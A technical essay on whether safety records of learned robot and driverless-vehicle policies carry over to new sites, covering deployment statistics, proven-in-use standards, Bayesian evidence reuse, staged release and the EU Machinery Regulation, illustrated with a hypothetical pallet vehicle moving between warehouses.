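*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserts and solders cables in electric motors. The researchers all work for the robot's maker, Neuromeka, and ran it on the company's own production line in South Korea. In 5 hours and 10 minutes it made 108 motors, with three cables each. Of the 324 insertions and solderings, 322 (99.4%) succeeded. The other two failed because the robot wrongly judged a cable to be fully inserted. A worker found both during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.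 The paper also reports 99.4% as a product-level pass rate, but if the two bad joints were in different motors, only 98.1% of the motors were right first time.

The robot had no fence. A neural network detected nearby people and objects from laser measurements and slowed or stopped the arms. This learned monitor performed a safety function, although Kim and colleagues call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Workers came to load or unload every 12 to 15 minutes, about 25 times in total. Even if the monitor responded correctly every time, 25 approaches can only rule out a failure rate above about 11% per approach.

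*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Siemens team had more trouble when it trained π0.5 to put transparent bags of accessories into boxes at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The team collected about 900 demonstrations in a laboratory copy of the work cell, then another 2,535 at the factory. It also installed lights and fixtures to keep conditions constant. The final success rate still "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, where they could prevent the box from closing.

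The paper gives no overall success rate, but one can be estimated from its percentages. In one of the two unrestricted trials, two kinds of error each occurred in 7.7% of failed attempts, which fits 1 in 13. If each trial had 13 failures in 30 bags, the robot succeeded about 57% of the time. But 26 failures in each trial would give the same percentages and a success rate of only 13%.

The largest detailed count comes from an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric storage bins. It combines learned vision with movements that engineers designed. *Stow* (2025) covers 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, and human observers checked the outcome of each.

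| How the robot made room | Attempts | Success | Item not inserted but kept in the gripper | Item dropped, damaged or badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It used free space | 79,795 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| It pushed other items aside | 20,204 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The overall success rate was 85.9%. With separate counts like these, another warehouse can adjust the result to its own mix of conditions. If its bins were fuller and the robot had to push items aside in half of its attempts, the success rate would be about 79%, and the share of dropped, damaged or badly placed items would rise from 4.8% to 6.6%. This assumes that both kinds of attempt are as difficult there as at the first warehouse. The robot damaged goods in 244 attempts, but the published outcomes have no category for danger to people.

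The only figures for several prominent deployments come from the companies themselves. These figures appear in Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, in a Chinese report by 辛 (2026), *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*, and in People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

| Company and task | What the company reported |
|---|---|
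| Figure, loading sheet metal at a BMW plant | over 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts in its car factory | 98% success, up from 90.2% four months earlier |
| Xiaomi, sorting console covers and folding crates | 90% success at each |
| Aitu, separating pieces of fabric | 97% success with one type of fabric |
| PIABOT, work at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error |

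Figure's targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift and to need no human interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says the company did not share how well the robots met these targets. At exactly 99%, about 300 of the roughly 30,000 cycles would have had a misplaced part. BMW's press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, by Torka, calls the pilot successful and announces a newer robot for a different job, sorting parts. The pilot's record will be of limited use for that job because both the robot and the task have changed.

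A success rate of 98% also leaves a lot of work for people. *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026) gives a cycle time of 76 seconds and notes that the robots still need human intervention. At that pace, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles, and seven or eight of them would fail. Xiaomi's robot worked its first eight-hour shift in a car factory by November 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

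### Driverless cars in new cities

Driverless taxis have the most public exposure data of any machines with learned policies, partly because US regulators require their operators to report crashes. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

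Such comparisons need a separate human benchmark for each city. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in one city and six in another. The benchmark should be 2.4 for a fleet that drives 90% of its miles in the first city, and 4 for one that divides its miles equally. If a fleet's rate rises from 0.6 to 1.0 as it expands from the first mix to the second, it still has 75% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Analysts also have to correct for crashes that never reach police records. The US road safety agency estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries go unreported.

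A combined figure is weak evidence about a city the fleet has just entered. Austin accounted for only a small part of Waymo's miles in that comparison. Deaths are too rare to compare, even across all four cities. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have less than one death over the same distance.

Driving in new cities has also revealed problems that don't show up in crash rates. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district counted at least 19 times that school year when Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, sometimes after the company had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall for about 3,000 cars in December. It isn't clear that the move to new cities caused the problem, since Phoenix and Los Angeles have school buses too.

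Conditions can also change in a familiar city. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. Waymo said that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes send confirmation requests to remote staff, and that too many cars had sent requests at once.

### Accidents after conditions changed

Conventional software can also fail in a new environment. In March 2019, two driverless haul trucks collided after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. Press reports at the time attributed the collision to lost traction on a wet haul road. These trucks use satellite positioning to follow mapped routes under rules that engineers wrote, so the failure probably did not involve a learned policy. The pallet vehicle's conventional stop could fail the same way on B's wet ramp.

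In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Learned and hand-written parts of its software failed together. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Classifiers of this kind are normally learned. Engineers had written the software that ignored her earlier movements whenever the classification changed, made no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid false alarms. The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause.

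A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 led California to suspend the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misclassified this as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was an engineered response that made sense after most collisions. Public accounts don't establish whether a learned component made the misclassification.

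### Biases in field records

Operators rarely choose their first sites at random. The ENEOS team looked for a process with useful data and a clear control objective, and the Siemens team fixed the lighting and the position of the boxes. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain. These are sensible places to start, but their early records are too favourable to predict performance at harder sites.

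Companies can also choose which results to publish. If a robot makes an error once in 1,000 tasks, it has about a 10% chance of completing 2,283 tasks without one. Over ten shifts of that length, it has a 66% chance of at least one error-free shift. PIABOT's error-free shift is much weaker evidence if the company picked it from several than if it had announced the test beforehand.

Human help can hide nearly all of a policy's failures. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on the job, an operator watched every attempt and could take over. The human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, although the policies alone initially succeeded much less often. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that people remotely assisted its cars 2% to 4% of the time. A crash rate would not show this help. If staff at warehouse A had stopped the pallet vehicle in 12 of its 3,000 missions,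 each time preventing a dangerous failure, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate without their help would be about 6.5 per thousand missions instead of 1.0.

Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. The US crash-reporting rules do not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and the school district found those cases because its buses have cameras.

Finally, long records often combine several versions of the software. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amazon's Robin robots had handled more than two billion packages by 2023. That total includes packages handled before a learned model replaced hand-written rules for choosing where to grip. Similarly, if the pallet vehicle's developer had retrained the policy after mission 2,000, only the last 1,000 missions would come from the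 version that is moving to B, and the bound would be 3 per thousand.

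## Deciding that a new site is similar enough

Even a long operating record comes from sites other than the one where the next machine will work. Before the pallet vehicle moves, somebody has to decide whether warehouse B is similar enough to warehouse A for A's record to count. People do this by checking B against a list of permitted conditions, applying a rule for reusing experience, measuring how much the sites differ, or counting the old record only in part.

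### Checking the site against a list

This list is the ODD. For road vehicles, ISO 34503 groups the entries under three headings: scenery, such as junctions and road surfaces; environmental conditions, such as wind and rain; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. A warehouse owner could list slopes and floor types under scenery, damp and lighting under environmental conditions, and people and forklifts under dynamic elements.

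An ODD can be restrictive, covering only the conditions it lists, or permissive, covering everything it doesn't exclude. If B has a mirrored wall and mirrors aren't listed, B is outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote a restrictive ODD in a programming language so that a computer can check the entries against each other. For example, a rule can require lanes wider than 2.6 metres if trucks are listed. The restrictive kind seems safer for a learned policy because designers can't list everything that might cause it to make mistakes. But they can't list every harmless feature of a building either, so assessors will often treat an unlisted feature as permitted.

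A bigger weakness is that a list of permitted conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs. Suppose the vehicle's ODD allows wet floors and slopes of up to 10%. Warehouse B passes, but so would a warehouse where every mission crosses a wet ramp. The list also reflects what the designers intended, which may include conditions that nobody has tested. The 3,000 missions at A included 60 on wet floors and none on a ramp.

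Combinations of conditions are missing too. If 30% of B's missions involve a wet floor, 5% use the ramp and the two are unrelated, then 1.5% of missions use a wet ramp. If the ramp leads to an outside door where rain blows in, the figure could be close to 5%. The vehicle needs 58 centimetres to stop on the wet ramp, compared with 23 on the dry ramp. Skoglund and colleagues note that their language could attach probabilities to entries, but their example doesn't.

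ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions a vehicle will actually meet. The target operational domain may overlap only partly with the ODD and is often broader (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*).

Another option is to build the list from recorded data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes. A list built from A's missions would at least leave out the ramp. But it would have no limit on grip unless the vehicle had recorded it.

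### Rules for reusing experience

Several safety standards let a developer rely on a component's past operation instead of showing that it went through the standard's full development process. IEC 61508 and the car standard ISO 26262 call such a component "proven in use". The aviation software standard DO-178C uses the term "product service history".

| Rule | What has to match | Minimum experience |
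|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-7, Annex D | Same software version, "similar" pattern of inputs | 3 million clean hours for SIL 1, 30 million for SIL 2 (95% confidence) |
| IEC TS 61508-3-1 | Same combinations of inputs at the same relative frequency, identical hardware | No fixed number; covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| ISO 26262-8 | Same or nearly the same item, with an analysis of any changes | 12 million hours to support one failure per 10 million hours (70% confidence) |
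| DO-178C | Controlled versions, relevant operating environment | No fixed number; the applicant agrees it with the authority |

The vehicle's 300 hours at A are far too few under either rule that sets a minimum number of hours. They are one ten-thousandth of what SIL 1 requires.

ISO 26262 requires fewer hours than IEC 61508 mainly because it accepts less confidence. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* shows the calculation. At 70% confidence, the factor of 3 in the zero-failure bound falls to 1.2, so showing an average of 10 million hours between failures takes 12 million hours without a failure instead of 30 million. At that confidence level, the method can underestimate the failure rate three times in ten.

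The rules differ more on how alike the two uses have to be. Annex D of IEC (2000) lets a developer add up hours from several sites if the version is identical, the input profile is similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), the technical specification in the table, is much stricter and requires the developer to document every combination of inputs, sequence of execution and timing relation that the claim covers. Those that will occur in the new use must have occurred in the old one "with the same relative frequency", and the developer has to justify the forecast of the new use.

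Warehouse B fails this test because wet floors go from 2% of missions to 30%. If read literally, the test would also fail warehouse A in a wetter month. The test is nearly impossible to pass for a policy that steers from camera images, since the exact same image almost never recurs. The specification warns that analogue inputs could make the demonstration difficult and suggests dividing the inputs into groups. An owner could group images into wet and dry floors, but this works only if the policy is equally reliable on every image in a group, which is part of what the owner is trying to establish.

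Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the statistics require the old and new inputs to have identical, not just similar, distributions. They imagine software with a hidden maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs, which never appears in the old record. If the new use matches the old one except that this combination occasionally occurs, the software will occasionally fail, however good its record. They also describe a real assessment in which the developer was sure that the software didn't depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

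Peter Ladkin was on the German committee that drafted a replacement for the older conditions, which he considered too lax. In a message reproduced in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013), he says the aim was to make the relevant statistics of the new use identical to those of the recorded use.

A contributor to the same mailing list went further in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, arguing that one hour in an environment counts as much as a thousand, because no amount of running there will reveal a fatal flaw that appears only in a different environment. This is true of the ramp, which A doesn't have, but not of wet floors. About 60 of the 3,000 missions at A were on wet floors, whereas 30 missions would probably include one or none.

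According to the automation company Omron, a claim for a complete subsystem can still be made under IEC 61508 if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way, but it needs further analysis and testing. Analog Devices points out that the standard gives no guidance on which differences matter, and itself suggests temperature range, power supply and the spread of inputs. A good analysis for the pallet vehicle would also cover grip and slope, but the analyst would have to think of them.

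### Measuring the difference

Similarity can be measured as a number instead of judged yes or no. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure how well a set of test scenarios represents the conditions a vehicle will meet. They divide the conditions into categories, such as rainy, urban and night, and calculate the total variation distance between the mix in the tests and the mix the vehicle will meet. If B has 65% dry level missions, 30% wet ones and 5% on the ramp, its distance from A is 33%, with 28 points from the extra wet floors and 5 from the ramp.

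Nobody knows B's true mix before the vehicle works there, so the method combines observations with an assessor's prior belief. The belief counts as a number of imaginary observations, n₀. If the assessor expects a share y of wet trips, and k out of n observed trips are wet, the estimated share is

(n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n)

The assessor can give a range of values for n₀ and y instead of choosing one of each, and the method reports the lowest and highest distances. Site B logged 400 forklift trips, of which 120 were wet. If the expected wet share is anywhere from 10% to 50% and n₀ is from 5 to 20, the distance from A, counting only wet and dry, is between 27% and 29%. With 40 trips, 12 of them wet, it would be between 21% and 35%. These intervals cover only disagreement about the prior. Sampling error in the 400 trips adds another four or five points in each direction.

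In the paper's example, the researchers generated 1,600 driving scenarios and deliberately oversampled difficult conditions, for example by giving bad weather 1.4 times its usual weight and night 1.25 times. They report a distance from real conditions of less than 0.5% and call the scenarios highly representative. However, the frequencies and weights they list give a distance of about 11% between the scenarios and the assumed road mix. The reported distance seems to be so small because the example uses the scenarios' own counts as its observations of the road, so it mostly compares the scenarios with themselves.

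Their treatment of dependence is more useful. They link road type to weather and speed, and time of day to traffic, because multiplying separate frequencies can badly misjudge how often combinations like the wet ramp occur. They also suggest drawing prior beliefs from public statistics, such as weather archives and traffic surveys. A warehouse owner might use local rainfall records and the forklifts' route logs.

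### Sensor data and the failure to find a difference

Engineers can avoid having to define categories by comparing raw sensor data with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of readings could plausibly come from the same source. One version trains a program to predict which of two warehouses an image came from. If it is right much more than half the time on new images, the sites look different.

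The visible difference between two sites does not measure the difference in danger. If B's walls are blue and A's are grey, the program will tell the sites apart nearly every time, although the vehicle may drive equally well past both. If B's floor has a slicker coating of the same color, the program may do no better than chance while the vehicle slides. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, changing the colors of the camera image did no harm, whereas covering part of it caused many failures. An image distance weights every visible change by some rule. Unless engineers have checked that rule against failures, a small distance is no reason to expect a small change in the failure rate.

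Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019), in *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, tie their test to a given set of requirements. This is a sensible correction, because a collection of images could represent B well enough to test whether the vehicle finds the pallet but be useless for testing whether it stops in time.

A statistical test for differences between sites can mislead when the sample is very large or too small. With 10,000 images from each site, a test will usually detect that shrink-wrapped pallets appear in 50% of images at A and 52% at B, a difference that hardly matters. With 100 missions at B, it may easily miss a condition that occurs in 1% of them, because there is a 37% chance that the condition never comes up. Because a test may find no difference simply for lack of data, such a result is a poor basis for approval. B would be more likely to pass the less data its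 owner collected.

An equivalence test reverses this. The owner first states the largest acceptable difference and then has to show that the real one is smaller. For example, the owner might need to show that fewer than 5% of missions at a third warehouse, C, are on wet floors. If 4 of 200 logged missions are wet, the 95% upper bound is about 4.5% and C passes. If 1 of 50 is wet, the observed share is still 2%, but the bound is about 9%, so C fails until more logged missions bring the bound below 5%. The owner still has to justify the acceptable difference with an argument about failures, for instance by using the frequency-ratio bound.

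### Partial credit for the old record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that assessors tend to either accept an old record in full or discard it. They propose giving it partial credit through conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the least favorable result among all priors compatible with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that applied this idea to a system in a new environment and to a replacement for an old system.

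Their example concerns a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The assessor wants confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in the new setting, and starts with three beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the failure rate in the old setting is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is also an 80% chance that the rate in the new setting is at most 1 in 10,000.
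- There is a 90% chance that the new setting is no worse than the old one.

The researchers report that 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting can replace about 120 in the new one. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding the 1,000 old ones raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%.

Constructing an unfavorable prior by hand shows where such results come from. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst priors in this kind of problem are "degenerate", which here means that all the probability sits on a few points. The prior below has four cases and is consistent with all three beliefs.

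| Case | Failure rate, old setting | Failure rate, new setting | Prior probability | Chance of 1,000 clean old scenarios | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Only the old one safe | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 13% |
| Only the new one safe | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither safe | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 37% | 5% |

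The last column is each prior probability multiplied by the chance of the clean record, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. Before any driving, the first and third cases give 80% confidence in the new setting. After 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting, that confidence rises to 82%. About 160 clean scenarios in the new setting would have had the same effect.

So the old record is worth roughly a sixth of its length here, which is the same order of magnitude as the published figure. But the published confidence levels look too high. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting as well, this prior gives 84.7%, lower than the published 89.9%. A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the result from a prior that the method allows. The paper leaves out the proof of its theorem, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

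### Why old evidence saturates

More clean scenarios in the old setting make the fourth case less likely, because a car that fails once in 1,000 scenarios would eventually fail there. They can't rule out the second case, in which the old setting is safe and the new one isn't. The 10% given to that case reflects the assessor's doubt about whether the new setting is at least as safe as the old one. Even if "safe" meant a failure rate of zero, unlimited clean driving in the old setting would bring confidence to only 70/(70 + 10), or 87.5%.

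With the rates in the table, the confidence peaks at 83.5% after about 2,200 old scenarios and then slowly falls. This counterintuitive fall occurs because a very long clean record fits a perfect old setting better than one with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and this prior pairs the perfect old setting with a dangerous new one. An assessor who finds that pairing implausible can rule it out by adding a further belief, but would then have to defend that belief.

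The third belief matters far more than the length of the record. Suppose the vehicle's owner applies the method to the 3,000 clean missions at A, with the same 80% starting beliefs and no missions at B.

| Belief that B is no worse than A | Guaranteed confidence that B's rate is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 91% |
| 99% | 97% |

The figure in the top row is lower than the 80% the owner started with because a worst-case prior can include a 20% chance that only B is safe, and the clean record at A rules out that case.

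The starting beliefs also need evidence. An 80% chance that B's rate is at most 1 in 10,000 is a strong opinion about a warehouse where the vehicle has never worked. If both starting beliefs were 50%, the clean record and a 90% belief that B is no worse would give 71%. The old record would then raise confidence by more, but the final confidence would be lower.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90% belief on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but no formula connects those numbers to 90%. The share could fall while the danger rises. If adverse scenarios cause a failure once in 1,000 in winter but twice in 1,000 in summer, with low sun and more cyclists, their contribution to the overall failure rate rises from 0.14 to 0.18 per thousand. The researchers plan to derive the belief from their distance measure, but a distance has no direction,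 so it can't by itself determine which setting is worse.

### Four answers for warehouse B

| Method | Result for warehouse B |
|---|---|
| ODD checklist | Accepts B, if the list allows wet floors and 10% slopes |
| IEC's rule for reused software | Rejects the record, because the frequencies differ and there are too few hours |
| Distance between condition mixes | 33%, with no agreed limit to compare it with |
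| Conservative Bayesian credit | 83% confidence with a 90% belief that B is no worse, 69% with an 80% belief |

In this case the rejection is the easiest answer to defend, though it gives the owner no guidance on what to do next. The checklist allows a ramp that the vehicle has never used. The Bayesian figure of 83% can't really be used, because it requires 90% confidence that B is no worse than A, and nobody could honestly claim that when difficult conditions rise from 2% of missions at A to 35% at B.

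The owner could make such a claim believable by first running the vehicle at A in a wetted aisle with a temporary ramp, both harsher than anything at B. It would then be reasonable to believe that conditions at B are no worse than those in the trials. The distance measure can help in planning these trials, because the list of differences behind the 33% shows which conditions they need to include.

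All four methods can also be wrong about the same site. A warehouse might have the same layout, loads and share of wet floors as A, but a slicker floor coating. It would pass the checklist, its frequencies would match, its images would look the same, and an assessor who knew only those facts would be nearly certain that it was no worse than A. A technician would find the difference in an afternoon by pulling a loaded sledge across the floor with a spring scale.

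### Acceptance trials

A short trial at B can provide more evidence about B than the whole record from A. Given the wet floors and the ramp, the 3,000 clean missions at A put an upper bound of 6.5% on the dangerous failure rate at B. Two days of work at B, with 200 missions and no dangerous failure, would lower that bound to 1.5%, and those missions would also include features of B that no one had listed. But two days in dry weather would leave out most of the wet floors, and if the day's conditions determine the outcome, the 200 missions count as only two independent observations.

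A targeted trial combines both records. To limit the rate at B to 1%, the owner needs 300 clean missions in B's mix: 195 dry, 90 wet and 15 on the ramp. The record at A already contains all the dry missions and 60 of the wet ones, so only 45 new missions are needed, which takes less than half a day. For a limit of 0.1%, the owner needs 150 ramp missions as well as the 840 wet ones calculated earlier, which would take about ten days in total. As before, this assumes that each type of floor is equally dangerous at both sites. The shorter trial also gives only weak evidence about the ramp. If the vehicle failed dangerously on 5% of ramp missions, all 15 would still go well 46% of the time.

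Taking physical measurements can reveal such a weakness sooner than counting failures. For example, an unexpectedly long stop is a warning even if the vehicle hits nothing. There is no settled method for deciding when to end such a trial. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists stopping rules and the estimation of remaining risk among the open questions in testing driverless cars.

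### Staged release

A staged release controls who is at risk while the evidence comes in. For the vehicle, it might go like this:

1. With people kept out, technicians measure grip on each type of floor and stopping distance on the wet ramp, with sandbags as the load.
2. The vehicle completes the 45 targeted missions in closed aisles.
3. It starts normal work on dry, level routes only, at reduced speed and under supervision.
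4. The owner adds wet floors and then the ramp, each after a number of clean missions fixed in advance.

Slowing from 1.5 to 1 metre per second shortens the stopping distance on the wet ramp from 58 centimetres to 26. However, slow missions are weak evidence about fast ones, so the owner should count them separately. After a dangerous failure, or a supervisor's intervention to prevent one, the vehicle should go back at least one stage. If the developer then retrains the policy, the counts for every stage start again from zero.

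In the first stage at the Yokkaichi plant, operators could approve each of the policy's suggestions because a distillation column changes slowly. A vehicle that issues ten commands a second can't wait for a person to approve each one, so its early stages have to rely on empty aisles and low speed.

Staging handles rare dangers badly. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an owner who knows nothing else about the vehicle, a clean record of any length gives only a 50% chance of another equally long one. Doubling the number of missions at each stage therefore carries the same risk each time, although it looks cautious. People in the later stages depend on the conventional stop for protection, so its stopping distance needs checking at B before anything else.

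### Who has to prove what

The formal rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the old record. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) says that the end user has overall responsibility for making sure the safety system meets the standard, even if a supplier does the assessment. At a minimum, the user needs evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable", recorded operating hours, firmware revision records, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones.

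The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it gives the owner a reason to collect data. B counts as different until the owner shows that it is similar, so missing data delays the move. If B counted as similar until somebody proved otherwise, the owner would gain by not measuring the floor.

Requiring a new site to have exactly the same input distribution as the tested one would stop all reuse, because no two sites have identical distributions, and even one site's changes within a year. It would also lead to more injuries if the vehicle is safer than the forklifts it would replace. A workable rule would require the owner to show that a short list of physical quantities stays within tested limits, and to run new trials for any that don't. The effort should depend on the consequences of failure. A checklist and a week of supervised work may be enough if a failure only leaves a pallet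 in the wrong bay, but not if people rely on the policy to stop the vehicle.

The owner can't decide alone whether site B is similar enough. The developer knows which conditions the training data covered and when each version of the policy ran, while the owner knows the site's conditions, such as how often the roof leaks. A contract could require the developer to publish the tested ranges for grip, slope, load and lighting, with the number of missions in each, and require the owner to measure the same quantities at site B.

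A common compromise is to require that a new system be "no worse than the existing system". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find versions of this requirement in European transport safety, in the US Food and Drug Administration's "substantial equivalence" for medical devices and in proven-in-use claims. Its meaning depends on which existing system is used for comparison. The vehicle at B could be safer than the forklifts it replaces but more dangerous than the same vehicle at A. Comparing it with the forklifts helps show whether the move is worthwhile, while comparing it with the vehicle at A helps show whether A's record can support the move.

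Small differences between sites can also add up. If each move goes ahead because the new site's failure rate is at most 10% higher than the last one's, a difference that no practical trial could detect, the rate can nearly double after seven moves. Owners can avoid this by comparing every new site with the conditions of the original trials instead of with the most recent site.

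## What standards, certifiers and the law require

European machinery law deals mainly with the state of a machine when it first goes on sale, and leaves the workplace largely to the employer. It doesn't require the owner to compare warehouse B with the original trials at A. Most technical standards divide responsibility in a similar way, though one Austrian certifier asks for statistical evidence about the conditions of use.

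### What a certificate covers

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, sets out how an outside assessor, called a notified body, certifies a machine. In a type-examination, the assessor examines the maker's technical documents and at least one specimen of the machine. The certificate identifies the type of machine, lists any standards the maker applied and any conditions, and is valid for at most five years.

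Machines have to be safe when used as the instructions intend or "under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". An occasional wet floor in a warehouse is foreseeable, so a maker probably can't escape responsibility for wet floors by leaving them out of the instructions. But the certificate doesn't have to name a site, and the declaration of conformity that the maker signs has to give a site address only for lifting machinery that is permanently installed in a building and can't be assembled elsewhere.

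Every copy of a given version of learned software is identical, so the one vehicle examined represents the software of the whole fleet. But the software's failure rate varies from site to site, and the examination doesn't include a sample of sites.

The approval also applies to a particular version. The maker must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the body must approve it. The vehicle must be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation, and its log of safety software versions must go back five years. A developer who retrained a safety-related model every month would produce 60 versions during one five-year certificate, each with its own failure rate. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) argues that robot-safety standards offer no clear way to recertify a machine whose behavior changes after deployment, and that certifiers should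 approve each update to such a machine.

### The pallet vehicle under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Driverless trucks aren't on its list of products that need special procedures, so the pallet vehicle's maker can do its own assessment. Devices that detect people are on the list if a supplier sells them separately. That supplier can do without a notified body only by following harmonised standards, which are European standards the Commission has officially recognised as a way to meet the law.

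A notified body must assess safety components that perform a safety function, use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It must also assess systems of this kind that the maker builds into a machine, but then it examines only the system, not the whole machine.

As long as a conventional function stops the vehicle for people, no notified body has to examine the learned policy. But a learned model could easily become part of a safety function. This would happen if the maker added a model that classifies the floor as wet or dry from camera images, and the stop function used the result to choose its braking distance.

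The regulation has new rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that perform their own safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The maker must account for the risks of the intended area when designing how the machine moves, and the instructions must specify "the characteristics of its intended travel, working areas and danger zones". Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both. If it needs remote supervision, the supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of its movement, and the machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is off. Meeting the supervision requirements at B could mean installing new cameras and improving radio coverage.

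The most useful rule for a move to a new site is an older requirement on brakes. Self-propelled machines must slow down and stop safely "under all the operating, load, speed, ground and gradient conditions allowed for". If the instructions allow wet floors and 10% slopes, the maker must ensure that the machine can stop safely on a wet 10% slope, even if no vehicle has ever driven on one. This requirement is stricter than an ODD checklist because it covers combinations of conditions as well as each condition by itself.

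The law sets no maximum failure rate for the learned policy and no minimum number of test missions. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the technical documents must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the "development, testing and validation processes used". If they described 3,000 missions, 60 of them on wet floors, an assessor could question whether 60 was enough, but the regulation sets no minimum for wet floors.

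### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so the term could cover any trained model or only models that keep learning in use. Engineers usually freeze a model's parameters before installing it. If the term covers only models that keep learning, the maker of a vehicle with a frozen vision system for detecting people could assess that system itself; otherwise, a notified body has to examine it first. The dispute matters most for systems built into a machine, because a frozen people detector sold separately would probably need outside assessment anyway, until there are harmonised standards that fit it.

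The wording gives some support to the narrow reading. "Evolving" normally means still changing, and the risk assessment must cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior after it goes on sale. The recitals in the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), exempt "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) classes a trained model that no longer learns as static and deterministic, because the same input always produces the same output.

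A frozen network meets the exemption's first condition because it can no longer learn, but it isn't clear that it meets the second, because nobody programmed it in the usual sense. The recitals also cite the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as reasons for outside assessment, and freezing a network doesn't make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data. According to DGUV Forum (2025), a journal of the German accident insurers, classical methods can't provide a rigorous safety proof for AI in machine protection. The systems are fundamentally deterministic, but tiny changes in conditions can make them appear otherwise.

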